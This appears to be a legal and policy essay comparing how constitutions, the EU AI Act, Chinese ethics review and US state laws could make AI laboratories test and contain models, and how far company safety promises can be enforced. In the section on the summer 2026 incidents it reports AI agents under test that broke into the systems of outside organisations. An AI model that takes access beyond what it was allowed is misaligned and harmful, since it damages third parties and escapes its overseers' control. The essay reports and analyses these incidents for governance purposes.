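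Even so, his proposals would do little about the laboratory in Athens, because nearly all of them concern the use of AI to make decisions about citizens. He does want private developers to answer for systems that produce harmful or unlawful outcomes, but an untested model still in the laboratory has not produced any. A constitution could adopt all his proposals and still leave the training of powerful models to ordinary law.

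Evripidis Stylianidis, the government's lead lawmaker on the revision, said that the changes would be a lasting guardrail on the use of AI, in the Associated Press's paraphrase. He is right that the clause would be lasting, because once it was in force, only another two-parliament revision could remove it. It might therefore outlast several generations of AI technology, which is also a reason to avoid technical detail.

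It is more doubtful whether the new article would restrain anyone. In the June committee session, according to enikos.gr, Stylianidis said he had no illusion that a constitutional provision was enough to deal with a phenomenon that crosses borders. He called it a necessary direction for the legislature, the administration and the courts, which is a good description of a programmatic clause. He wanted Greece to be the first country to mention AI in its constitution, and he saw the article as a bridge to European and international law.

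Stylianidis also told the committee that the constitution should provide for an independent authority to which citizens could report violations of their rights through AI. This would have answered part of Komaitis's criticism, but the sentence that parliament approved does not provide for one. The next parliament could add it. A clause modeled on Article 9A would give every person a right to protection from serious dangers caused by AI and put an independent body in charge of that protection. To cover the Athens laboratory, the clause would also have to require developers to test powerful models before using them, leaving the technical thresholds to statute. The resident could then complain to the regulator and, if it did nothing, challenge its inaction in court.

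### A brain-reading headset in Chile

Chile has already tested a broad technology clause in court. In October 2021 it amended Article 19 of its constitution so that scientific and technological development must serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. The amendment requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect, in particular, brain activity and the information that comes from it. The opening idea is almost the same as in the Greek clause, but the Chilean drafters put it inside an existing right to life and personal integrity.

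This made a practical difference because Chileans can defend that right through a fast procedure called the *recurso de protección*. Anyone can go directly to a court of appeal if an illegal or arbitrary act harms or threatens one of the constitutional rights it covers. The procedure can be used against private companies as well as the state.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, used it against Emotiv, an American company. He had bought its Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them with the free version of the service. Girardi argued that this put him at risk of being hacked, having his brain data exploited commercially and being identified from it. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it handled the data lawfully. The Santiago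 Court of Appeal rejected his case.

In August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Emotiv kept anonymised user data for research, and the judges held that accepting general terms of service was not the specific consent that research on people requires. They also held that the authorities should examine a new technology of this kind before companies sell it for public use. The court ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it held on Girardi and told the health and customs authorities to assess whether the sale of the device and the handling of its data complied with the law.

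A private person won an order against a foreign company, and the amendment was part of the court's reasoning, so a clause about technology serving people is not always decorative. It is harder to establish how much the amendment contributed, because the judges also relied on the older constitutional protection of privacy and on a statute about scientific research on human beings, which supplied the rule on consent. The bill meant to give the amendment detailed content had been before Congress since 2020 and had not become law when they ruled. The court might well have ordered the same deletion without the amendment.

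The order also had a narrow practical reach. Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties, so Girardi's victory gave other buyers of the headset no right to have their data deleted. The court left the health and customs authorities to reach their own conclusions. It is also difficult to check that a company has erased files from servers abroad, although a company that wants to keep selling in Chile has some reason to obey.

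The data in Girardi's case came from his own brain, Emotiv's possession of it was easy to prove, and deleting it was a simple remedy. The resident of Athens would have none of these advantages. Someone who used the same procedure against a Chilean laboratory for skipping safety tests could at least plead a threat, since the procedure does not require that harm has already happened. But they would still have to connect an unreleased model with a danger to their own life or integrity.

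### Removing a defence in Minnesota

Some American proposals would change which constitutional arguments AI companies can make. In March 2026, a bipartisan group of Minnesota legislators introduced SF 4114, a bill to ask voters whether the state constitution should say that AI has no right to free speech. The senate referred the bill to its judiciary committee, according to *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026).

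Senator Erin Maye Quade, one of the sponsors, argued that free speech protects human beings and that AI programs are platforms built by people. She cited the lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after using a Character.AI chatbot. The company claimed constitutional protection for the chatbot's output. A federal court ruled against it on that point, and the parties later settled. Maye Quade wanted to stop companies from escaping punishment with the same argument under Minnesota's constitution.

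Critics of the proposal think it misidentifies the speaker. John Coleman, of the free-speech group FIRE, called AI a tool that people use to write, research and communicate, and said that its users and developers keep their own rights. If he is right, a court that read the amendment broadly might deny protection to an essay that someone wrote with a chatbot's help. Read literally, the amendment could accomplish very little, because the chatbot's developer would claim its own rights instead of the chatbot's.

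Kevin Frazier, of the Cato Institute, objected that state constitutions traditionally add to people's liberties, while this amendment would subtract from them. His point that a state amendment cannot reduce First Amendment protection matters more in practice, because a developer in Minnesota could lose the argument under state law and still make it under federal law. Character.AI's First Amendment argument failed at that stage of its case without any such amendment.

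The proposal would not require anyone to test a model. At most, it would weaken one possible objection to a law requiring such tests, such as a developer's argument that restricting a model's output violates the model's freedom of speech under the state constitution.

### A right to compute

Other American measures would strengthen the developer's position. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. Any government restriction on these resources that infringes fundamental rights to property and free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply nearly the same test, known as strict scrutiny, to government interference with fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

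In Montana, the laboratory from the Greek example would be the one to sue. If a state agency ordered it to stop training until it had completed a set of tests, the laboratory could identify the order, the agency responsible and its own loss, and ask a judge to set the order aside. The state would then have to justify the order. Preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether these tests were necessary and whether a lighter rule would have worked. The state's case could be difficult to prove, because the technology is new and there is little agreed evidence about its dangers.

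The Montana act protects developers, but it also requires those who deploy AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. A clause that protects computing from the state, as Montana's does, is easier to enforce than one that requires AI to serve society, as Greece's does. Courts are used to telling a government to stop doing something, but they are much less willing to design a programme of precautions that no legislature has enacted. Technology companies also have the money and the motive to defend the first kind of clause in court, and Chilton and Versteeg found that constitutional rights fare better when organisations depend on them.

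Montana's right to compute is in an ordinary statute, so the legislature can repeal it or pass a later safety law that makes an exception. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. If it were adopted, courts could strike down a safety law that failed the constitutional test, even if a large majority of legislators had voted for it. Changing the test would require another amendment, approved by two-thirds of the voters. Federal safety rules would still prevail over either state's provision.

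## Whether safety rules reach research inside the laboratory

Article 16 of the Greek constitution makes research free and requires the state to promote it. If a regulator ordered the laboratory in Athens to test its models, the laboratory would surely cite that article, and most European laboratories could make a similar argument. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The text of Article 5(3) of the German constitution, the Basic Law, gives research even stronger protection. The Basic Law lets ordinary statutes limit freedom of expression, but it lists no grounds for limiting research. German legislators may therefore restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life or health.

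The argument that these clauses keep the state out of AI research runs roughly like this.

1. The constitution protects scientific research from the state.
2. Training an AI model and experimenting on it are scientific research.
3. A duty to run safety tests, report the results or wait for approval restricts that research.
4. Nothing of constitutional rank justifies the restriction while the model is still in the laboratory.
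5. So the state may not impose the duty.

In Germany and the EU the first premise is plainly true, and the third is true of most useful duties. The second, that AI development is scientific research, is harder to assess. In 1973 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court defined research broadly, as any serious and methodical attempt to find the truth. Studying why a model deceives its users meets that definition, but raising a coding assistant's scores before a launch is arguably engineering, and the people who do it usually keep their findings secret. Commercial funding does not settle the matter, because EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research for the purposes of that law. If a laboratory's work were not protected as science, the laboratory would have to rely on its freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Court of Justice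 allows legislators to restrict much more readily.

The fourth premise is the weakest. European states already license much research, including clinical trials, animal experiments and work with dangerous pathogens. German scientists need a permit to import human embryonic stem cells. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's genetic engineering act, even though the act's rules on liability and on a public register of sites also applied to scientists' field trials. The judges held that scientific uncertainty about the long-term effects gave the legislature a special duty of care, which favoured regulation.

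There is a good argument for exempting small models from such licensing. Laboratories can argue that these licences protect a patient or an animal, or contain something physical, whereas a model in training is a file of numbers and most experiments on models endanger nobody. The argument for exempting every model became much weaker after July 2026, when AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

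Courts would still examine how heavy the duty was. Under the usual European proportionality test, a restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, help achieve it, go no further than necessary and have benefits that justify the burden it imposes. A duty to report escapes would very probably pass. A ban on training any model above a certain size would be harder to defend, because the government would have to explain why inspections or better containment were not enough.

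### What the Swiss constitution forbids

Switzerland's constitution guarantees freedom of research in Article 20, but Article 119 bans all forms of human cloning and interference with the genetic material of human reproductive cells and embryos. Article 119 requires the federal legislature to put these principles into law, and Swiss statutes impose criminal penalties for violating them. A scientist could not rely on Article 20 to justify editing an embryo, because the same constitution prohibits it.

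Legislators would find it hard to copy this prohibition for AI. A prosecutor can recognise cloning when it happens, but nobody may know that a model is dangerous until after its developers have trained it. Technical detail in a constitution also becomes outdated. Article 119 originally allowed doctors to create only as many embryos as they could implant at once, which hindered genetic testing before implantation. Loosening the limit required a national referendum in 2015.

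Article 118b of the Swiss constitution, which voters approved in 2010, is a better model. It covers research on human beings and requires an independent body to confirm, before a biological or medical study begins, that the participants are protected. An equivalent clause on AI would leave the choice of tests to legislation and require someone outside the laboratory to review a dangerous experiment before it began.

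### Disclosure as speech in the United States

The US Constitution has no clause on freedom of science, so a US laboratory would rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. The limit on compelled speech is relevant because many AI safety laws work mainly by requiring companies to disclose information.

Courts are fairly tolerant when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its own services, following *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising. They are less tolerant when the state requires opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws on this ground. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might harm children, and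 the court blocked this requirement even though the assessments were for officials rather than the public.

An AI company could argue that an essay on how it manages catastrophic risk is an opinion on a controversial subject. That argument would be much harder to make about a report that a particular model reached a particular outside system on a given date. A legislature worried about the First Amendment therefore has good reason to require factual reports of this kind.

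### Two exemptions in the AI Act

EU legislators excluded research from the AI Act in two provisions of Article 2, though no constitutional court had forced them to.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI that its makers "specifically developed" for scientific work and that has such work as its "sole purpose" once in use. This exclusion can last for the system's whole life. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the work is entirely commercial.

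The most detailed study of these provisions is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly. The words "specifically" and "sole" suggest that an exempt model must be both built and used only for science. The Act's preamble also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

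Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product-oriented research from the EU's chemicals regulation. The regulation defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, in order to study the misbehaviour, would be scientific. A system that devises better training methods for the company's next model would be product-oriented, and the Act would apply once the company began using it.

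Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. CERN's particle accelerator is enormous but is used for research, so scale does not reliably distinguish research from product development. Purpose is not much better, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. Still, a frontier developer would struggle to show that any of its most capable models has science as its only purpose.

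The exemption for earlier testing is therefore the one that matters most to companies. It ends when the provider places a model "on the market" or puts a system "into service". Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". A company whose Paris staff rely on an unreleased coding assistant has arguably put it into service and so lost the exemption for it.

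General-purpose models complicate this reading, because the Act applies to them only when a provider places them on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research before that point. Pistillo responds by citing Recital 97 of the preamble, under which a model also counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Developers nearly always connect a model to other software before their staff use it, so on this view few internal models fall outside the Act. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly extends the duties to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service or affect the rights of people in the Union.

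This reading is reasonable, but much of it depends on a preamble, which can explain the articles of an EU law but cannot override them. The reading also concerns models that staff are using, whereas Article 2(8) was written to exclude models that a company is only testing.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, took a different approach in its 2024 convention on AI. Article 3 excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing takes place in a way that has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A test can therefore bring research under the convention before anyone releases or uses the system. Testing a system's hacking ability with unrestricted internet access would probably do so. But the convention binds states, lets them choose how to deal with private companies, and contains no fines.

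### The break-ins of summer 2026

An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which attributes the broadest confirmed role to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The break-in also affected customers in the EU.

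Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. The models' instructions described a closed simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) notes that the two companies' incidents differed in severity and that the attacks at first went unnoticed.

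In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. Researchers also revealed that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages.

These events are a difficult case for the AI Act because the harm happened outside the laboratory, during an activity that the Act appears to exempt as long as it stays inside. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but both July disclosures came shortly before the Commission could enforce them.

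### Does an escaped model enter the market?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins and that lawyers disputed its power to do so. The AI Office had asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not imagined agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as "put into service". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remarks and an unnamed Commission official's answer. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing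 phase, but said that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's comparison does not identify which article of the Act applies. Under Article 3, a provider makes a model available on the market by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", and OpenAI did not supply its agent to Hugging Face. The official's phrase about an effect on the market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a "significant impact on the Union market". But that definition describes the dangers that providers of covered models must manage, not which models the Act covers.

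Some of the Commission's other arguments are better. In September it told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including tests like these, "might constitute market placement", and that it would judge each incident separately. This argument, which is close to Pistillo's reading, would be strongest if OpenAI's staff also used the research model for their ordinary work in Europe, and weakest if the company had only run it in experiments in America. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, objected that the Commission's case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

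*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a further argument from the Commission, that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. This argument is strong for any model that the company already sells in the EU, because the provider owes these duties whatever the model is being used for. For a model that the company plans to release, the argument has to overcome the exemption for testing before release. For a research model that the company never releases, the duties may never begin.

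The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills part of the gap. Signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to reassessing them after serious incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies had kept these commitments. But the code is voluntary, so companies can decline to sign it, and it cannot extend the Act's scope.

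Another possible basis for applying the Act is that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex points out. Anthropic's tests arguably took place in such conditions, since the models had a live connection to the internet, whether or not anyone intended it. However, the Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory to gather data, and breaking into three uninvolved organisations was not the models' intended purpose. Even if the exemption did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model.

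On the wording alone, Scannell seems to be right about a model that its developer has never released or put to ordinary use, and probably wrong about a model already on sale. No court has ruled on the question, and one might still side with the Commission, because EU judges interpret legislation in light of its purpose. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued to MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission already acted on a similar view when it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on the RubyGems incident.

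Even if the Commission won the argument about scope, it would not always have a suitable remedy. It can order a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but these orders have little effect on a model that was never available. Pandit observed that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He thought it was more important to work out how to prevent the next incident, perhaps by restricting models' internet access until the company had fixed its safety problems. Such an order would regulate testing directly, which the anonymous official said the Commission would not do.

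Lagodinsky believes legislators should amend the Act if the exemption proves as broad as companies hope. In his view, the risk arises when the developer has access to a technology, rather than when the public gets it. An amendment could borrow the Council of Europe's idea and end the exemption for any test that could foreseeably reach outside systems, which would leave most academic experiments exempt.

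### Ethics review in China

China regulates research more directly. In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which took effect that December. The measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, and cover research on people and animals and other research that may create ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive areas.

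The leader of a project applies to this committee before starting work. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. It examines the project's risks and the plans for controlling them, and can approve the project, require changes or reject it. It must keep checking approved projects while they run.

Some research needs a second review by outside experts, which a local or national authority arranges. This includes research on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks, and certain systems that combine humans and machines. Organisations can skip the second review if another government approval already examines the ethics of the work.

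China's better-known rules on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company training a model for its own use could therefore be outside those rules but still need ethics approval under the ethics review measures. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures to adapt the review system to AI.

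The review would probably not have stopped something like the Hugging Face incident. The expert list does not mention computing power or hacking ability, so a developer could argue that it did not cover a security test. The developer also appoints the committee that conducts the first review. The committee can ask good questions about containment, but its members may be reluctant to delay the company's most important project.

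Researchers and organisations break the rules if they start research without approval, go beyond what the committee approved, or obtain approval by fraud. Their employer or the supervising authority can then order them to stop and discipline them. Under China's law on scientific and technological progress, authorities can also recover public funds, confiscate illegal gains, publicise serious violations and bar offenders from state-funded research for a time. A ban on state funding would hurt a university laboratory far more than a rich technology company.

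There appears to be no published case of an AI developer punished under the measures. The best-known Chinese prosecution over research ethics is an older one in biology, that of He Jiankui, who used forged ethics documents and announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. In 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The case shows that a determined researcher could easily get around a paper review, and prosecutors needed a separate criminal law to punish him.

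### Internal use under American state laws

California and New York have passed laws that expressly cover a developer's internal use of a frontier model. Neither law requires the developer to get permission for an experiment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws, as they stood in January 2026, with a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

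| Law | Internal use | What officials can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Regular risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | No register of covered developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered | Regular risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | No protection for whistleblowers |
| Proposed federal act | Developers must hand over material on request, but enforcement depends on outside release | Code, training data and model weights | Officials must already know whom to ask |

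New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Officials will be able to see from its register which companies are building frontier models, but not which models those companies are using internally.

Both state laws impose some duties when a developer decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and Kwon and Casper object that neither defines the word. A hundred engineers using a model every day would surely count, but a single automated research system that runs thousands of experiments with hardly any human involvement might not if the company measured use by the number of employees. The computation the system uses or the permissions it has would be a better measure.

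A quarterly summary of an internal system can also be out of date, because the system may change every week as engineers retrain it and connect it to other tools. Regulators can ask for a new report on each version of a product, but internal systems often lack such clear versions. The two state laws do not specify which changes require an update before the next summary is due.

Officials also receive the company's summary of its risk assessment without the test data behind it, and neither law provides for an independent check of the summary. When a company sells a model, customers, journalists and outside researchers may find faults that the company missed or kept quiet about, but they don't have access to an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. An AI inspector with similar access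 could check whether a test environment was really closed before the test began.

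## Promises to put safety ahead of the capability race

No one can enforce a promise to put safety first, even with an inspector inside the laboratory, unless the promise specifies what it requires. Companies and officials use such phrases to mean at least four different rules, and proving a breach of each rule takes different evidence.

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence of a breach | Easiest way around it |
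|---|---|---|---|
| Safety wins every conflict | Decision-makers choose the safer option whenever it clashes with speed or profit | Minutes, messages or testimony showing that they saw the clash and chose otherwise | Deny that there was a clash |
| Fixed share | A set percentage of money or computation goes to safety work | Accounts or computing logs | Relabel other work as safety |
| Stopping rule | Work halts when a model reaches a defined level of danger | A test result above the limit, and logs showing that training continued | Conclude that the model is just below the limit |
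| Release test | The company tests a model before releasing it | The dates of the test and the release | Run a weak test |

Taken literally, a rule that safety always takes priority would prevent nearly every release, because a company can almost always lower the risk a little by testing for another month. In practice, the people applying the rule have some tolerable level of risk in mind. Unless they write it down, a critic can show that they took a risk but not that they broke the rule.

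A rule that requires testing before release is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare the test date with the release date. But unless the rule sets a pass mark, a company could get a bad result and release the model anyway. The rule also doesn't slow the race to build more capable models inside the laboratory.

### What governments have written

No national text appears to rank safety research above building more capable AI in a way that anyone could check. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. But the assessment mainly covers prohibited content, and the rules behind it commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but each company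 defines what is acceptable.

The United States government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is titled *Winning the Race*. On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories endorsed internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). None of these measures specifies what a company should do when safety work would delay a model. The only real tests of whether companies put safety first are therefore their own promises, some of which they repeated to governments at the 2024 Seoul summit.

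### A third of the research budget

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading AI scientists called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Outsiders cannot tell how far companies are from that target, because companies do not publish comparable figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims only that his company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. The best public estimates are based on counts of papers. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, and in 2024 Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues put the share at 1% to 3%. These estimates are old, and papers are an imperfect proxy for spending, since companies do not publish much of their safety testing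 and publish even less of their capability research. Janků, Reddel and colleagues, in *We have no science of safe AI*, also conclude that companies' spending on safety is a small fraction of their spending on capability. They contrast this with nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where spending on safety often exceeds spending on capability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government made the one-third proposal law and a company with a $9 billion research budget was spending $450 million, or 5%, on safety. The company would need to raise that to $3 billion. It could do so by moving $2.55 billion out of capability research or by reclassifying existing work as safety research.

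| Existing work | Annual cost | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities | $450 million | Safety | Safety |
| Training models on human feedback to follow instructions | $1,500 million | Product quality | Alignment |
| Protecting the company's computers and model files | $600 million | IT security | Safety |
| Reducing factual errors for business customers | $450 million | Product quality | Reliability and safety |
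| Total under the new labels | $3,000 million | | |

The company would now comply without having funded any new experiments, and none of the new labels is plainly false. Training on human feedback, for example, can make a model refuse dangerous requests, and Janků and colleagues include it among the main current safety techniques, but it also makes the product easier to sell. They call it "safety-washing" to present improvements in capability as progress in safety.

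The company could also shrink the total by reclassifying $7.65 billion of its training runs from research to product development. That would leave $1.35 billion, a third of which is $450 million.

A company should not be the final judge of which of its work counts as safety research. Tax authorities already review what companies count as research when they claim tax credits, so outside classification is possible, though companies would argue over the categories. A regulator could publish a closed list of qualifying work and count dual-purpose projects at half their cost, but honest disagreements would remain. OpenAI, for example, has written that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, which makes the cost of building those models hard to classify as safety or capability spending.

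A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the specific safety goals it has published. An auditor could count the people working on a named project without deciding what counts as safety research.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computation

OpenAI made the best-known promise to give safety research a fixed share of computing power. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

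The promise covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured "to date", in 2023, so the company could have kept it in full while safety's share of the total kept falling. If capacity grew fourfold in a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the new total, and after another such year it would be 1.25%. OpenAI also had not specified how much the team would get in any given year, so it could claim to be on schedule until near the end of the four years.

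The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never come close to providing the promised fifth. OpenAI appears not to have published figures that would confirm or refute this. Its computing logs could have shown what the team received, but nobody outside the company had a right to see them. The consequences for OpenAI were bad publicity and the loss of some prominent researchers.

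### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI had gone much further in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It was worried about a race in the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

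Almost every condition in the clause is a matter of opinion. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI, and a rival that disagreed would have had no contract to sue on. OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause, though by September 2026 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race. Many people would call Anthropic safety-conscious, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not close to AGI or did not share its values, and nobody could prove otherwise.

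OpenAI then left the promise out of its current principles, which it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). No authority had to approve the change.

### What the attorneys general required

Two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, have imposed a safety priority that is much closer to binding. In October 2025 Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In return, the company's directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can also require changes to a model and halt its release.

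This rule puts safety ahead of profit, names the people who owe the duty, and lets officials go to court over it. But a breach is hard to prove. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The condition applies to directors rather than executives, so an attorney general would probably have to show that the warnings reached the board and that its members considered money when they responded. Directors who want to release a model can usually find a reason connected with the mission, such as the benefits to patients or students.

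Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The deletion may have little legal effect because the condition expressly mentions safety and security, but it does not help an official who has to argue that the mission requires caution.

The Foundation's control of OpenAI is another weak point. Microsoft owns 27% of the company and other investors and employees own 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, leaving the Foundation with about a quarter of the shares. The Foundation formally controls OpenAI, but the article describes the company in practice as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

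Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried to enforce its original purpose by suing the company and its leaders. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit mission. After a three-week trial in Oakland in May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims.

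The outcome leaves open whether a court would hold an AI company to its founding promises, but it does show that the deadline for suing can be a practical problem. Musk had three years to sue (Fortune, 2026), and when a company retreats from a promise gradually, it may be unclear when that period starts. A public official with a continuing right to notice of changes is in a better position than a founder who has left.

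### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had the most developed stopping rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the original policy required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

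The promise always had exceptions. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that the first version allowed one in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was looser, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

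On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real materials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which said that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible".

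Williams and Freund also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Any company that measures its own models under a stopping rule has the same incentive, which is a strong argument for having someone else do the measuring.

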